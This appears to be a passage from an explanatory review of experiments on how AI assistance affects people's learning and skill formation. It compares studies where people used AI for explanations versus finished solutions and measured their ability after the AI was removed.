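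Some of the facts on the card would also be hard to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90 per cent on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62 per cent on those with one to four, and 86 per cent on those with none, but a user who could count the traffic lights in a blurred picture would not need the AI. The figure for daytime or overcast weather, 75 per cent, is more useful because users can usually see the weather.

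On a second task, onboarding had no effect. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that was right on 69 per cent of them and explained each answer in a sentence. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which the model was much better or much worse than usual, so that participants could learn where it failed. Displaying the rules beside the questions without onboarding made people less accurate.

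One possible reason is that advice to ignore the AI helps only people who have a better answer themselves. Most people can make a fair guess about a traffic light, but a person who has never studied a subject gains little from learning that GPT-3.5 is weak in it. A study could test this by giving the same onboarding to people who know the subject and people who don't; if the explanation is right, only those who know it should improve.

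## Tests after the AI is taken away

Whether a person has a better answer than the AI depends partly on what she has learned from the work, and an AI that does some of the work may change how much she learns. Researchers study this with a removal design. They measure how well people do a task alone, let them work with the AI, then take it away and measure them alone again on new cases. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes unaided ability before and after as K₀ and K₁, so that the change is

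ΔK = K₁ − K₀

People also improve through practice, so a study needs a comparison group that does the same work without AI. Suppose the clerk judges 75 of 100 past applications correctly on her own, 82 with the loan model, and 76 after the bank removes it, so her ΔK is 1. If colleagues who practised without the model went from 75 to 79, their ΔK is 4. The model raised her score by 7 points while she was using it but reduced her learning by 3 points.

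This design tests what people have learned about the task, which for the clerk is lending. Her 76 correct judgements are no evidence that she can predict the model's output or knows where it errs, but they help to interpret her earlier 82. If she had understood why the outputs she accepted were right, some of that knowledge should have helped her with new applicants. Her score instead fell almost to its starting level, so most of the gain must have come from the help on her screen. Task knowledge also matters for catching errors, as the theoretical result of Chen, Feng and colleagues implies.

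### An explanation without an answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested which forms of AI assistance lead people to learn. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned. A simulated "Meal Assistant" provided the help. It was always right, but participants were told only that it was right most of the time.

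The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so going from 50 to 75 per cent correct scores 0.5. If people got worse, the score is the share of their original accuracy that they lost. Each experiment also included questions that people answered without AI, after which they were told whether they were right, sometimes with an explanation.

| Help from the AI (Gajos and Mamykina) | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, if told only right or wrong | Afterwards, if also given an explanation |
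|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of help improved people's choices while the help was available. Only people given the explanation on its own learned significantly more than those who were simply told whether they were right. Making people answer first, a forcing design that can reduce overreliance, did not help them learn.

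Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw only an explanation had to work out which meal it favoured, whereas people who saw a recommendation could skip that step. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure how carefully anyone read. They also never compared the three forms of help within one experiment. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, but this difference probably doesn't explain the result, because a repeat of the third experiment with volunteers supported the same conclusions. The study can't show how long the knowledge lasts, because the typical participant finished it in about six minutes.

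### Opposite results when people choose how to use the AI

A chatbot will supply an explanation, an answer or both, depending on what the user asks for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers, most of them junior, build two features with Trio, a Python library they did not know. One group could use an AI assistant that would give explanations or write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

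Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the hand-coding group averaged 67 per cent. Anthropic describes this as 17 per cent lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39). Several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

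The researchers watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Pattern of use (Shen and Tamkin) | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
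| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The first three patterns average 69 per cent, weighted by the number of people in each, and the last three average 33 per cent. The gap is partly a product of the method, because the researchers classed patterns as high-scoring if they averaged at least 65 per cent. A more serious problem is that the developers chose their own way of working. Everyone was new to Trio, but a developer who already understood asynchronous programming, the technique Trio is for, might have asked better questions and also done better on the quiz even without help. Anthropic does not describe a quiz before the task that could rule this out, and it acknowledges that the analysis does not establish cause.

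Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect on average. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI, and about 70 per cent of them did, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Students took a short test beforehand, another right after the essay, and a third a week later, when they also wrote a second essay. They had no AI for the tests or the second essay, and they did not know the later tests were coming.

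Students without AI access scored 56.3 per cent on the test that followed the essay. Those with access scored 7.2 points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. But they were also more likely to break the rules during that test, and excluding all students who admitted doing so reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, nobody broke the rules and the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = .068). The approximate 95 per cent interval is −0.3 to 8.1 points, so some lasting benefit is likely but not certain.

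A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by whether the AI had worked with them, for instance by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. The table shows how each group differed from students without access, in standard deviations.

| Use of the AI (Contractor and Reyes) | Share of AI users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
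|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who let ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Only about six students were in this group, and they too had chosen how to use ChatGPT. Their drop in essay quality was statistically significant, but their lower test score could easily be due to chance.

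### When help costs more

Researchers can influence how much help people take by deducting points for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could click for help from a simulated AI, which revealed the position of one object and was never wrong. Participants earned 1 point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

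| Middle stage (Wu and colleagues) | Average requests | Gain from first to last stage, in correct objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Help at 0.18 points | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Help at 0.1 points | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

The groups' gains rank as they would if cheap help had replaced practice, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests with a significance threshold of 10 per cent. Two-sided tests give p-values of about .14 for the difference in requests between the two prices and .20 for the difference in gains between cheap help and none. Accuracy in the last stage was the same in all three groups. The clearest sign that cheap help did harm is that people who had received it took longer over each puzzle after it was removed.

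In a further analysis, the number of requests was unrelated to how much people improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, although the interval for this effect barely excludes zero. This doesn't show that waiting causes learning, because people who enjoy puzzles might both wait longer before asking and learn faster.

The experiment also shows that people's performance with AI help can overstate how well they will do without it. The researchers used everyone's performance in the middle stage to predict their performance in the last. On average, the predictions were 0.22 correct objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for the rest. So if two people had done equally well in the middle stage, the one who had used the AI would tend to do worse alone.

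### Asking for explanations or for solutions

Fan sorts these studies by what the researchers assigned at random. In some, they assigned the form of the help. In others, they assigned only access to the AI, and in a third group they assigned nothing and relied on records of use. The meal and puzzle experiments belong to the first group, and the studies of developers and students to the second. Fan points out that even studies in the first group do not control what people do with the help. Someone may read a hint passively, or use a complete answer to check their own.

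Whether people asked for explanations or solutions could account for much of the conflict between the results for developers and students. Most of the students who used ChatGPT had it explain things, while half of the 24 developers in the table used the assistant mainly to get code written or fixed. Testing whether this causes the difference requires experiments that steer people towards one kind of use. Fan summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Access to GPT-4 (a model from 2023) improved their performance on maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice performance by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. According to the news site PsyPost, students with the unrestricted version felt that they had learned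 as much as their peers.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered learners towards using the same AI in a way that left more of the thinking to them. This raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments, but did not raise them in the other two. Withholding solutions does not guarantee learning. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which direct feedback led to revisions more often than prompts that only asked students to reflect.

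The kind of request doesn't fully explain the results either. Developers in the three better patterns averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who coded by hand, whereas students who used ChatGPT for explanations did better than students without it. Differences between the tests may explain this. Developers without AI had to fix more errors, which was good practice for a quiz on debugging. Students with AI access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which is useful before a test of facts. AI may harm learning less when it takes over work that people won't later need to do themselves.

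Studies over months or years mostly observe what people choose to do. The trade outlet PPC Land reports on a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months. With generative AI, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and closed-book exam scores fell by 20 per cent. Contractor and Reyes add that exam scores fell mainly among pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other pupils scored the same as them.

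Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower rating gains. Among recent entrants who had reached one of those contests, a shift towards practice showing these signs was associated with better contest results (p = .055). Strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, so these signs are an uncertain measure of AI use.

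Experts may lose skills they already have. Yao cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other things may have changed at the same time, but a decline of that size would matter to patients.

### A removal test for knowledge of the system

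The tests in these experiments asked about food, code, puzzles and gene editing. To find out what people have learned about the AI itself, researchers would have to remove its outputs and explanations and then ask about the AI. For the clerk, the test could go as follows:

1. Before using the model, she predicts its output on new applications, says how changing one field would alter it, and marks the cases where she expects it to be wrong.
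2. She works with the model and its explanations, and finds out which borrowers repaid.
3. The bank removes both, and she answers the same kinds of question about other applications, once immediately and again some weeks later.

A comparison group would work with the model but see no explanations. The researchers would score knowledge of lending separately from knowledge of the model, since a user can gain one without the other. If the clerk's own judgements improved only from 75 to 76 per cent while her predictions of the model's output rose from 60 to 75, she would have learned a lot about the model and almost nothing about lending. The model would have to be wrong on many of the test cases, as in Hase and Bansal's procedure. The simulated AIs in the meal and puzzle experiments never made mistakes, so their users had no error boundary to learn.

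Some experiments on prediction and teaching come close to testing people after the AI is taken away. Hase and Bansal, and Arora and colleagues, removed the explanations before asking people to predict a model's output, but only within a single session, and participants weren't using the model for their own work. In the study of the music recommender AuPair, participants who had been taught how it worked still benefited from the lesson on the fifth day.

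After the last test, Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how many answers they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students without AI access thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their scores, far more than the measured 3.9. Those with access put the gain at 3.0. Because access was randomly assigned, the difference suggests that experience with ChatGPT made expectations more realistic. Individual students can still overestimate or underestimate their gain when the average estimate is accurate, and a student can estimate her own gain well without knowing which statements about gene editing ChatGPT would get wrong.

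Many users may rely on their knowledge of the task to notice an AI's mistakes. For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about how they decide when to use AI. Their main criterion was whether they could check the result, which mattered more than deadlines or the difficulty of the task. One said that she used AI only for things she already knew how to do. Interviews can't show whether these developers check as well as they think. But if their checking does depend on what they know, a developer who learns less about a library because the assistant writes the code also becomes less able to catch the assistant's errors. Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging questions offer some support for this. A more direct test would have been to show their participants some of the assistant's answers about Trio, including wrong ones,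 and ask which to reject.
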